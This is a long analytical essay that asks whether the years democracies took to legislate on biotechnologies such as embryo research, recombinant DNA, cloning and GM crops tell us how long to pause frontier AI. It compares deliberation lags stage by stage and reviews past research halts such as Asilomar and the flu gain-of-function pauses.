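# Do the Years Societies Took to Legislate on Biotechnology Tell Us How Long to Pause AI?

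## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

Since the 1970s, legislatures in many countries have had to decide what scientists and companies may do with genes, human embryos and engineered crops. After a biotechnology first alarmed the public, they often took years, in some cases more than a decade, to pass a statute that answered the main question in dispute. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises questions that look at least as large, and some people conclude from this history that governments should halt or slow the most advanced AI for a similar number of years, so that the public has time to decide what it wants.

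In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath urged the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He held up as a model the Warnock committee, which from 1982 to 1984 worked out what British law should allow in fertility treatment and embryo research. He took the example from Baroness Harding of Winscombe, who had used it in a debate three weeks earlier (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). But Harding had asked for an inquiry like Warnock's, with ethicists and philosophers on it, and not for a halt. Lord Tarassenko, who thought a moratorium unenforceable, supported Harding's proposed commission instead. Peers therefore used the same precedent to support two different policies. It fits the inquiry better, because clinics went on treating patients while Warnock's committee sat.

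### The argument in four premises

Politicians and campaigners tend to state part of the argument and leave the rest to the listener. Written out, it runs like this:

1. Past societies took N years to get from public alarm about a biotechnology to settled law on it.
2. The causes of that delay also operate for AI.
3. Deliberation is worth little if the technology settles the question first.
4. Only a pause or a slowdown prevents that.

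Therefore governments should pause or slow AI for about N years.

The fear that AI will move faster than deliberation is the part of the argument heard most often in politics. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), presented a bill to stop building AI data centres in the United States as a way "to give democracy a chance to catch up". In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), warned that the pace of AI could leave governments and human rights protections behind, and called on ministers to act immediately. One can share that fear and still reject a pause, since faster lawmaking would also narrow the gap.

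The open letter that made the idea of an AI pause famous, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appealed to precedent. "Society has hit pause on other technologies," it said, and a footnote listed human cloning and human germline modification among the examples. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked for a pause of at least six months, but it did not derive that figure from the history of cloning or of anything else. The Sanders bill has no fixed length either. The claim that the record of past halts fixes how long a new one should last is much more demanding than the claim that societies have halted technologies before.

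The usual reason for thinking that a technology can settle a question before the public does is the Collingridge dilemma, which takes its name from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects; by the time they see the effects, it has become hard to change. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, illustrates the dilemma with the internet's domain name system. Had its designers built it differently at the start, authoritarian governments might have found censorship harder. The dilemma only partly supports a pause, because a pause keeps a society at the stage where changing course is easy but most of the effects have yet to appear.

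Warnock's best-known proposal shows that deliberation can come in time without a halt. The committee recommended that no one should keep a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, when, as Harding told the Lords, embryos survived there for only a couple of days. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, four years before the committee started work, so Lord Hunt overstated its foresight when he claimed it had set the standard for IVF long before science made it possible. The committee did get ahead of long embryo culture, because the science was still well short of the 14-day limit. Whether AI leaves similar time to deliberate depends on how fast it advances, and the answer could differ from one use of AI to another.

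Even if all four premises are true, they are not enough to show how long to pause AI. N is counted from the moment of public alarm, while a pause would be counted from the day it began. If alarm about AI dates from the open letter of March 2023, more than three and a half years of N have already passed. A pause alone also provides time but no plan for using it. Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which distinguishes a simple pause from a "surgical" one, placed just before dangerous AI would arrive, and a "regulatory" one, which comes with a plan for political preparation. The premises also leave out the harm a pause could do, such as delaying the discovery of medicines or losing ground to a rival that did not stop.

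### Lags, delays, pauses and slowdowns

The *deliberation lag* is the time from public alarm about a technology to settled law on it. *Public alarm* here means the event or warning after which politicians treat the technology as a matter for political decision. *Settled law* is a statute in force that answers the main disputed question and that legislators do not soon reopen. Harding said that the 14-day rule had lasted 40 years and was now under debate again. That count starts with Warnock's report in 1984, but the rule became law only with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, so the lag ended in 1990. The law still counts as settled because the new debate came decades later, but it would not if legislators had reversed it after two years. Part of a lag may be *idle time*, in which no inquiry, consultation or bill was under way.

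Any figure for how long regulators took to respond to a technology depends heavily on which events are chosen as the start and finish. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from 2013, looks at high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. Such trading became possible in 1998, and 15 years later Congress had still passed no law on it. But the public controversy dates from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and five weeks later, on 10 June, the US Securities and Exchange Commission published new rules for halting trade in a plunging share. The rules were a pilot and left the larger argument open, so five weeks is not a deliberation lag either.

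The same notes distinguish *regulatory delay*, in which a technology works but can't be used until it is permitted, from *regulatory lag*, in which it is used without waiting for permission and the law follows later. New drugs face delay. Software, including AI, has mostly been subject to lag, which the notes roughly estimate at more than five years for high-frequency trading, more than six for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking. These are one person's estimates, and they start from the date a technology became feasible, which is usually well before any public alarm. The Lords debate suggests that AI regulation still largely lags. Tarassenko said that safety testing of models by Britain's AI Security Institute relied on voluntary agreements with the companies.

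Biotechnology has had both lags and delays. IVF clinics treated patients for years before Britain had a statute on them, whereas a company with a new genetically modified crop usually has to obtain approval before farmers can plant it. A table of dates doesn't distinguish a ten-year lag, during which the technology spreads, from a ten-year delay, during which it does not. A pause on AI for the sake of deliberation would turn a lag into a delay. The record of biotechnologies that spread while parliaments argued therefore shows how long the arguments took, but rather little about how a pause would have affected them.

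A *pause*, or *moratorium*, is a temporary halt to a defined activity. Scientists may adopt it voluntarily, a funder may make it a condition of its grants, or a legislature may impose it. Vermeer, following the legal scholar Valerie Bonham, distinguishes it from a ban, which people presume to be permanent. The activity can be defined narrowly. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, the Future of Life Institute explained that its proposed pause covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and not other AI research or products already on the market. A *conditional pause* lasts until stated conditions are met, however long that takes. For example, the institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in.

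In a *slowdown*, development continues at a deliberately reduced rate. The Sanders bill would pause data centre construction but only slow AI development. According to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*, it would halt construction completely until Congress had passed a series of safeguards. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres.

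### The technologies

Six biotechnologies supply the record:

- Recombinant DNA is DNA that joins segments from different organisms. Researchers learned to make it in the early 1970s, paused some experiments over safety fears, and met in 1975 at Asilomar in California to agree on how to resume.
- IVF fertilises an egg outside the body. It also made possible research on human embryos in the laboratory.
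- Embryonic stem cells come from very early embryos and can develop into any tissue of the body. Obtaining them normally destroys the embryo, which is the source of the dispute.
- Cloning produces a genetic copy of an existing animal. It became a political question for humans in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep.
- Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered, often to resist insects or weedkillers.
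- Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies from edited embryos, and later went to prison for it.

The other side of the comparison is *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Lords were debating *superintelligence*, a more distant kind of AI that would outperform the best human experts at virtually every task.

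### What makes a transfer sound

A *transfer* uses a duration from one technology to estimate the duration for another, and its *reference class* is the set of past cases behind the estimate. People disagree about which class AI belongs to. In *AI Needs You*, the technology policy specialist Verity Harding draws on IVF, the space race and the internet, and rejects the popular comparison with the atomic bomb. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, uses early nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph. Each choice would give a different N. The US Congress also debated human cloning for years without passing a ban, so a reference class limited to finished laws leaves out the slowest debates and makes lawmaking look quicker than it was.

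Some uses of history don't need a close match. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found writers using the analogy to borrow concepts, to learn what fails, and to make bold proposals thinkable. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be very similar, but in Hatz's account, carrying a policy directly from one to the other does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) avoided such a direct transfer. It took a lesson about transparency from the oil and tobacco industries but declined to suggest that AI would follow their path. The argument "Pause for N years because embryo law took N years" does make a direct transfer, since it takes the length of the pause from embryo law.

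The years a biotechnology law took can guide us on AI only if whatever caused the delay also applies to AI. The two technologies need not be alike in other ways. Suppose a parliament took ten years over an embryo law: two for an inquiry, two for consultation, one to pass the bill, and five in which ministers did nothing because other business filled the timetable. An inquiry into AI might well need two years too, if commissioners had to hear as many witnesses and reconcile moral views as far apart. A forecaster estimating when an AI law will arrive should probably also count the five idle years, since governments still run out of parliamentary time. But someone who argues that the public *needs* N years to think should leave them out, because nobody spent them thinking about the issue.

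Vermeer's study shows how easily a careful comparison can answer some other question. It sets four technologies side by side on the traits that Vermeer considered most relevant to governing them:

| Trait | Genetic engineering | Nuclear technology | Encryption | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses risks to safety or security | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dual use (civilian and military) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
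| Hard for newcomers to develop | No | Yes | No | Less so over time |
| Relies on physical things that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "No" on dual use for genetic engineering reflects policy at the time of Asilomar, and Vermeer warns that biotechnology and its threats have changed since. AI has no column of its own because Vermeer concludes that it "is like all these examples, and none of them" and that its place depends on how it develops. If AI poses grave risks, requires great resources and relies on hardware that inspectors can monitor, nuclear governance is the closest guide. If its risks turn out to be minimal, the internet is. If AI is both dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer leans towards the genetic engineering model and treats encryption as a warning, because American export controls failed to contain the software and hurt the country's own industry.

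That is a reasonable finding about which institutions to copy, but we can learn almost nothing about N from it, because none of the four traits causes slow legislation. Controllable hardware and high barriers to entry affect whether a pause would hold but do not shorten an inquiry.

Vermeer's account of how genetic engineers reached agreement, or failed to, does bear on duration. The recombinant DNA researchers were a fairly small community (about 140 people attended Asilomar), and they kept to technical questions of safety, on which evidence could change their minds. Heritable gene editing involved far more people, larger commercial interests and ethical disagreements that no experiment could resolve. When scientists called for a global moratorium after the 2018 births, many of their leading colleagues opposed it. The table nonetheless puts both cases in the same column, with the same four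 answers. An AI dispute over whether a safety test works might be resolved as the one at Asilomar was, but a dispute over whether anyone should build superintelligence at all looks much more like the one over gene editing.

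## How many years biotechnology laws took, stage by stage

Britain's law on embryo research is the example people quote most, and it gives three values of N, depending on the starting point. Parliament passed it 12 years after the first IVF birth, eight years after ministers appointed Warnock's committee and six years after the committee reported. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* summarises a 2023 talk in which Peter Braude, a doctor who lobbied MPs at the time, used the 12-year count. All three counts are right, but none separates time spent deliberating from time spent waiting.

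### Britain's twelve years

Between the first birth and the UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, the government and Parliament dealt with embryos in eight stretches:

- July 1978 to July 1982 (4 years): no inquiry, consultation or bill. In February 1982 a health minister, whose answer is in Hansard (1982), would say only that the department had asked medical bodies for their views.
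- July 1982 to July 1984 (2 years): Warnock's committee held its inquiry.
- July to December 1984 (5 months): ministers received responses to the report, and both Houses debated it.
- December 1984 to June 1985 (6 months): MPs considered a bill from Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist, to ban research on embryos. It ran out of time.
- June 1985 to December 1986 (18 months): the government neither consulted on embryos nor brought in a bill.
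- December 1986 to November 1987 (11 months): the government consulted on the parts of Warnock's report that the rows over embryos and surrogacy had, in the words of a minister in Hansard (1988), "somewhat overlooked". It then published a White Paper, its plan for a law.
- November 1987 to November 1989 (2 years): MPs debated the White Paper, and officials drafted the bill.
- November 1989 to November 1990 (1 year): Parliament debated the bill and passed it.

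Idle time comes to about seven and a half years. The stages of work come to a little under five.

Seven and a half years is a high estimate of the idle time. It includes two years in which officials were drafting a complicated bill, and it does not account for several later attempts by individual MPs to legislate on embryo research without government backing. It also includes the four years before 1982, when ministers had not yet taken up IVF as a political question. Doctors and scientists had already taken it up, and the Medical Research Council, which funds much of British medical research, called for an urgent review of its own policy within months of the first IVF birth. If public alarm starts when politicians take up a technology, the British lag began in 1982 and lasted eight years, of which three and a half were idle.

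The inquiry shows little sign of delay. Its members considered evidence from about 300 experts and organisations, and 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, a study of the debate on embryo research. A minister predicted that the report would appear in the second half of 1984 (Hansard, 1983), and ministers published it on 18 July of that year.

### What the idle years were worth

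If Britain's Parliament had acted several years sooner, it would probably have passed a different law.

On 15 February 1985 MPs backed Powell's bill by 238 votes to 66. That day they also heard of a petition against embryo research, whose organisers had collected 2 million signatures in less than two months. One MP called it the largest since the Chartists petitioned for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s (Hansard, 1985). Five years later, in April 1990, MPs rejected a ban on embryo research by 366 votes to 195, according to a record of each MP's vote by The Christian Institute, a campaign group (*Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*).

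*The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) traces much of the change to a campaign that scientists began in late 1984, after the first hostile debates. The campaigners argued that research would let doctors test embryos for inherited disease before a pregnancy began, a technique now called preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD). In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when pollsters asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases.

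At that point PGD had not yet been done in humans, and Powell demanded to see the projects that were supposed to achieve it. Serious work on PGD started in 1986. Five days before the 1990 vote, a London team announced the first pregnancy after PGD, and its leader, Robert Winston, thought the news had decisively altered opinion in Parliament. Johnson was one of the campaigners, so this account comes partly from the winning side, and a general election in 1987 had changed the membership of the Commons. But both votes are on record, and they had opposite results.

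So at least some of the idle years mattered. Supporters of the research can say that MPs used them to learn what it was for, while opponents can say that a lobby used them to wear Parliament down. Either way, subtracting the idle years from N does not accurately measure how long the public needed.

The case is also a poor precedent for a pause, because the evidence that Winston thought had swayed MPs came from research that continued throughout, under a voluntary licensing scheme from 1985. If research had stopped in 1985, Parliament would have had the same five years but much less evidence to learn from.

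### Ten cases

The table divides each of ten cases into the same stages. Figures are in years unless marked otherwise, rounded to about a quarter of a year, and the boundaries between stages are sometimes a matter of judgement. "Bill" includes bills that failed. Where stages cannot be separated, the table gives only the total.

| Case and question in dispute | Counted from | Idle | Inquiry | Consultation | Bill | Total | Wait to take effect |
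|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, embryo research (1990): may scientists experiment on embryos? | First IVF birth, 1978 | 7½ | 2 | 1¼ | 1½ | 12¼ | 9 months |
| UK, surrogacy agencies (1985): may firms arrange surrogacy for profit? | First commercial surrogate birth, January 1985 | – | – | – | – | ½ | None |
| UK, embryonic stem cells (2001): may embryo research serve new purposes? | First human embryonic stem cells, 1998 | – | – | – | – | 2¼ | Days |
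| UK, reproductive cloning (2001): may anyone implant a cloned embryo? | Court ruling, November 2001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | None |
| UK, revision of the 1990 Act (2008): which of its rules need updating? | Government review, 2004 | 0 | ½ to 1½ | 2¼ | 1 | 4 to 5 | Up to 2 |
| Germany, genetic engineering, including GM crops (1990): under what controls may it go ahead? | Scientists' appeal, 1974 | 10 | 2½ | 2½ | ¾ | 16 | 7 weeks |
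| Germany, embryo protection (1990): may scientists experiment on embryos or alter inherited genes? | Expert commission, 1984 | ¾ | 1½ | 2¼ | 2 | 6½ | 3 weeks |
| Germany, stem cell imports (2002): may scientists import cells they may not make? | First human embryonic stem cells, 1998 | 1½ | 1¾ | 0 | ½ | 3¾ | Days |
| Canada, assisted reproduction (2004): what should the law ban, and what should it license? | Royal Commission, 1989 | 3 | 4 | 4¾ | 2¾ | 14½ | Under a month for most bans; some parts never |
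| US, human cloning: should federal law ban it? | Dolly the sheep, 1997 | – | – | – | – | No statute after 29 years | – |

Idle time varies by far the most, from none to ten years. Without it, the broad British and German laws took roughly similar amounts of time. The 1990 British Act took a little under five years of work, its revision four to five, and each of the two German laws of 1990 just under six.

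The revision is a useful check on the figure for the original Act because it involved hardly any idle time that could be disputed. According to the UK government, the review began in 2004, followed by a public consultation in late 2005, a White Paper in December 2006, a draft bill in May 2007 and the Act in November 2008. However, those revising the Act started with a working regulator and 14 years of experience, which Warnock's committee lacked.

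Germany's genetic engineering law shows how misleading a total can be. The statute came sixteen years after the American scientists' warning of 1974, but the German parliament needed only ten months once the cabinet had approved a bill in July 1989. An article in the German politics journal APuZ (1991), which is sympathetic to the government, attributes the speed partly to good preparation. A parliamentary inquiry had already produced almost 200 recommendations. Safety guidelines also applied during the ten idle years. From 1978 they bound laboratories that took public money, and industry followed them voluntarily.

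In November 1989 judges in the state of Hesse stopped the chemical company Hoechst from building and running a plant to make human insulin, because no statute expressly allowed the use of genetic engineering. Researchers and companies feared that the ruling would in practice stop all such work, and demands for a quick law grew. In this case a halt seems to have sped up legislation, though the bill was already four months old. The Green party wanted the legislature to stop all genetic engineering for five years, including in laboratories already at work. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, rejected that proposal on the day it passed the Act.

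The German law on embryos came out within six weeks of the British one and banned embryo research, which the British law allowed. An expert commission under Ernst Benda had reported in November 1985, and the justice minister's first discussion draft followed in April 1986, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's papers. Politicians of all parties agreed early on that the law should forbid changes to inherited genes. They disagreed for longer over whether the federal government had the power to regulate fertility medicine as a whole, and whether to outlaw sperm donation and IVF for unmarried couples. After the summer break of 1990 they dropped the disputed points to save the rest of the bill. The six and a half years are therefore the time it took to agree on part of the question and postpone the rest.

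Canada took the longest to get from an inquiry to a statute. Norris and Tiedemann (2011) set out the steps in *Legal Status at the Federal Level of Assisted Human Reproduction in Canada*, a background paper for the country's parliament. The Royal Commission reported in November 1993 after four years. A first bill came in 1996 and died when an election was called the next April. Discussion papers and consultations followed, then a draft law in 2001 and 33 recommendations from a committee of MPs. The government introduced the resulting bill in 2002, but two parliamentary sessions ended before it passed, and ministers had to reintroduce it each time. It returned with the same text at the stage it had already reached, so the restarts added time but little further thought.

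Disputes over stem cells were settled faster. Britain only had to widen the list of research purposes in its 1990 Act, which ministers could do by an order that Parliament approved. In Germany, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zweiter Zwischenbericht der Enquete-Kommission Recht und Ethik der modernen Medizin* (2001), an inquiry's report on stem cell research, appeared 20 months after the inquiry began, and the statute followed seven months later. Both countries had already decided by law in 1990 how much to protect embryos. Canada had no such law yet and at first relied on guidelines that its health research agency issued in 2002 for the institutions it funded.

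### Fast laws on narrow questions

Britain's first commercial surrogate baby was born on 4 January 1985, causing a public outcry. Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies and their advertising, and the ban took effect on 16 July, about six months after the birth. Ministers later explained that a clear consensus on commercial surrogacy had emerged early in the responses to Warnock. The six months do not include Warnock's two years of work. The Act also did not end the argument, and in 1988 the government still listed surrogacy among the important topics awaiting a wider law.

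The cloning law was quicker still. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover embryos made by cloning, and 19 days later it was a crime to place one in a woman. Counting from the first alarm, when Dolly made the news in February 1997, the law took almost five years. The statute dealt only with implanting cloned embryos and left research on them to other rules. It was a stopgap that the revised general law replaced in 2009.

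Each of these laws banned a single practice that few people in Parliament wanted to defend. That agreement mattered at least as much as the laws' brevity. Canada's 1996 bill was also meant to be a quick first step, with prohibitions now and a regulatory system later, and it still failed. For anyone drawing lessons about AI, the fast laws make it hard to name a single length of time that a democracy needs. After Warnock's report was published, Parliament took a year to ban surrogacy agencies and more than six years to legislate on embryo research.

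### Where the count starts and stops

The starting events in the table are not all of one kind. Some are scientific firsts, some are official inquiries and one is a court ruling. A common starting point changes the comparison:

| Law | From the first IVF birth | From the start of the inquiry | From the inquiry's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, embryo research | 12¼ | 8¼ | 6¼ |
| Germany, embryo protection | 12½ | 6½ | 5 |
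| Canada, assisted reproduction | 25¾ | 14½ | 10½ |

Other start dates are also reasonable. Scientists first convincingly fertilised human eggs outside the body in 1969, and in 1971 the Medical Research Council refused to fund the pioneers of IVF, partly on ethical grounds. Counting from 1969 would give Britain a lag of 21 years. In Canada, according to Impact Ethics' *Human Reproduction*, feminist academics and women's health organisations were calling for regulation by the mid-1980s, and in 1987 a coalition formed to demand a Royal Commission. Counting from 1987 would add two years to the Canadian figure in the table.

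The end date is just as hard to fix. Britain had to amend its Act within two years because a section on confidentiality had, as a minister admitted in Hansard (1992), "unforeseen consequences". That technical repair hardly reopened the main question. The order on stem cells came a decade after the Act, the full revision came in 2008, and *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* now calls for fundamental reform of the rules again. Most people would still say that Britain settled the embryo question in 1990, because research has been legal under licence ever since.

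It is harder to say that of Canada's 2004 Act. Quebec challenged it almost at once, arguing that health was a provincial matter. In 2010 the Supreme Court split three ways and struck down much of the licensing system, and in 2012 the federal parliament repealed those parts and abolished the agency that was to run them. The bans on cloning and paid surrogacy, which Quebec never contested, survived. Canada therefore took 14½ years to settle what to prohibit, and spent more than 22 years on what to license without reaching a national answer.

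### Cases missing from the record

The table includes human cloning in the United States as an unfinished case. It has lasted 29 years so far, so it has no final duration to average. In its 2004 page *Canada*, the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group that favoured regulation, blamed abortion politics, the "culture wars" and that year's presidential election for the United States' failure to legislate on reproductive and genetic technologies. If so, more time for deliberation might not have helped much. Anyone who uses the table to estimate N has to decide how to treat unfinished cases like this one.

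Some technologies are missing from the table because nobody thought they needed a law of their own. German lawmakers compared gene therapy on ordinary body cells, which affects only the patient, to an organ transplant and saw no need for a special statute. They probably decided this fairly quickly, but there is no Act whose date could go in the table. In Britain, testing for genetic disease during pregnancy spread through the 1970s and 1980s under the 1967 abortion law. This testing raised some of the same questions about disability as PGD did, but no equivalent of the Warnock committee examined it.

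Leaving out deadlocks makes N too small, while leaving out technologies that society absorbed without passing a law makes it too large. Public memory is also biased toward laws that took longer to pass. Embryo research is well known partly because people fought over it for so long, whereas few people outside the field remember the cloning Act of 2001.

### Countries that copied one another

The ten rows are not ten independent observations, because many countries started from the British work. In 1982 ministers asked Warnock to consider "recent and potential developments in medicine and science" (Hansard, 1982). Seven years later Canada asked its Royal Commission to study "current and potential medical and scientific developments" (quoted in Chenier, *Reproductive Technologies*, 1994). Canada's 1996 bill would also have set the same 14-day limit on embryo research as Warnock. The introduction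 to Progress Educational Trust's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview* calls her report the basis of law on IVF and embryo research "the world over", but Warnock was a patron of the trust, and Germany's ban shows that the description is too generous.

Countries that borrowed from others did not always legislate faster. Germany did so on genetic engineering, as one would expect of a borrower. Its 1978 guidelines followed American safety rules, and its 1990 Act incorporated two directives from the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. But Canada took more than six years longer than Britain to get from inquiry to statute, even though Warnock's report was available before the Canadian commission first met. Canadians evidently still had to argue over how to answer the same questions, and over which level of government should decide.

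The European Community adopted its directives in April 1990 and gave every member state until October 1991 to comply. Adding a row to the table for each of those countries would provide less evidence than it seems to about how long democracies take to deliberate on genetic engineering, because much of the added data would count the same deadline again.

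## When biotechnology was actually halted, and for how long

Every figure so far measures how long people argued over a biotechnology, and laboratories and clinics kept working during most of those arguments. Britain took about twelve years to pass its embryo law and spent a little under five of them working on it. Embryo research continued throughout, so those twelve years are not a precedent for a twelve-year pause.

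German genetic engineers also kept working during the sixteen years their country took to legislate. Canada came a little closer to a halt. In July 1995, between the Royal Commission's report and the first bill, the health minister asked clinics and researchers to stop nine practices, including paid surrogacy and the sale of eggs and sperm. The request had no legal force, some clinics ignored it, and IVF continued as before.

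Scientists and governments did halt parts of biotechnology on other occasions, and these cases bear more directly on a pause:

| Halt | Who imposed it | What it covered | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, voluntarily | Two types of experiment | Until a meeting in early 1975 | 7 months | A vote at Asilomar |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | City council | Riskier experiments within the city | 3 months | 7 months | A city ordinance |
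| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | Scientists, voluntarily | Making the virus spread more easily between mammals | 60 days | 1 year | A letter from the scientists |
| US gain-of-function research, 2014 | Federal government, as funder | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Under 1 year | 3 years 2 months | A new funding policy |
| US "dangerous" gain-of-function research, 2025 | The president, through research funders | A wider range of pathogens | About 4 months | 15 months, then a funding ban | Not ended |
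| New Zealand, genetically modified (GM) organisms, 2000 | Government, by agreement and later by statute | Releases, and at first most field trials | 14 months, then 2 years more | 3 years 4 months | The expiry date in the statute |
| European Union, GM approvals, 1998 | A group of member states | New approvals | Until new labelling rules | 5½ years | Approval of a sweetcorn |
| Switzerland, GM crops, 2005 | Voters | Commercial growing | 5 years | 21 years so far | Not ended; runs to the end of 2030 |

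None of these halts stopped a whole field. The Swiss one, by far the longest, still lets scientists plant GM crops in research trials.

### Seven months without recombinant DNA

In June 1973, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire heard that a new enzyme made it easy to join DNA from different organisms. They asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one of his experiments with a monkey virus. A year later, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium,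 *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, so an escaped gene might spread.

The letter set no end date. Scientists were to hold off until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". But the letter called for an international meeting early the next year, which in practice worked as a deadline. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the halt. That can only apply to open research, since the Soviet Union was then building up a secret biological weapons programme.

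The meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote the rules that followed, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) how close the meeting came to breaking down. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for ending the halt without adopting the strict categories of experiment that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning the biologist Sydney Brenner suggested testing opinion on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands in favour. The next day an NIH committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

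The scientists could end their pause so soon because they had found a way to resume that most of them could accept. They would match each experiment to a level of containment, and use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Brenner promoted this second idea at the conference, and one group stayed up that night designing a safer virus. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

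NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months after the vote, and did not substantially relax the Asilomar rules until the end of 1978. The seven-month halt was therefore followed by almost four years of slowdown. The evidence that the work was safe came from research done during the slowdown. Fredrickson points out that the experiments that looked hazardous were the same ones needed to find out whether they were hazardous. By February 1978, Berg could count more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment.

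### Does Asilomar show that short pauses work?

The claim holds up fairly well if the pause is meant to produce safety rules that researchers will follow. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the halt slowed research only briefly and that shared rules then helped it move forward.

It is more doubtful that the halt prevented any harm. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. Her report concludes that the dangers that prompted the conference turned out to be practically nonexistent, and that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. It also finds that the conference seems to have improved laboratory safety in general.

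Asilomar is a weak precedent for public deliberation. Nearly all the invitees were molecular biologists, and the organisers limited the discussion to containment. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter asking for the halt to continue until the public had a way to take part, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers there, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits, and that this was "a social decision" (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*, 2025).

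In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) develop this criticism and apply it to AI. In their view, the Asilomar model lets the people who build a technology define what the debate is about and leaves the public to react. They see the same pattern in the Future of Life Institute, which held an invitation-only AI conference at Asilomar in 2017 and in 2023 published its letter calling for a pause. They also report that a group including veterans of the 1975 conference met in 2000 and judged the original model out of date. By then, opinion on biotechnology had polarised and many scientists had commercial interests.

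The wider argument began only after the pause ended. Journalists' reports from Asilomar brought recombinant DNA to national attention, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have set up a national commission made up mostly of non-scientists. Researchers lobbied hard against it, the feared accidents did not happen, and Kennedy withdrew his support. None of the bills became law, so the United States had a seven-month halt and about four years of public argument without reaching settled law. Grace thought it plausible that the conference had averted regulation, which would be a problem for people who want a pause so that a legislature can act.

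The scientists' narrow agenda is defensible. The largest ethical worry, that people would one day engineer other people, was not urgent in 1975. Germany could still outlaw changes to inherited genes in 1990, after years of genetic engineering in bacteria. Commercial questions were more urgent. Herbert Boyer, another signatory of the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and its shares doubled in value as soon as they went on sale in 1980.

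Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers a better example of public deliberation during a halt. Harvard University wanted to build a containment laboratory there, and in July 1976, after a hearing, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. According to Distillations, they visited laboratories, staged a debate between Nobel laureates and listened to more than 100 hours of testimony. They needed more than three months, so the council extended the halt. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance that allowed the research under the NIH guidelines and some additional rules of its own.

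A group of ordinary citizens took about seven months to reach a decision that the city then made law. But their question was narrow, and federal officials had already written most of the answer.

### Pauses on dangerous flu research

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. After an outcry over the risk of accidents and misuse, 39 flu researchers announced on 20 January 2012 that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both studies, called 60 days a reasonable start and said that researchers worried about an open-ended halt. Michael Osterholm, a government adviser on biosecurity and the director of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre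 at the University of Minnesota, thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan in that time.

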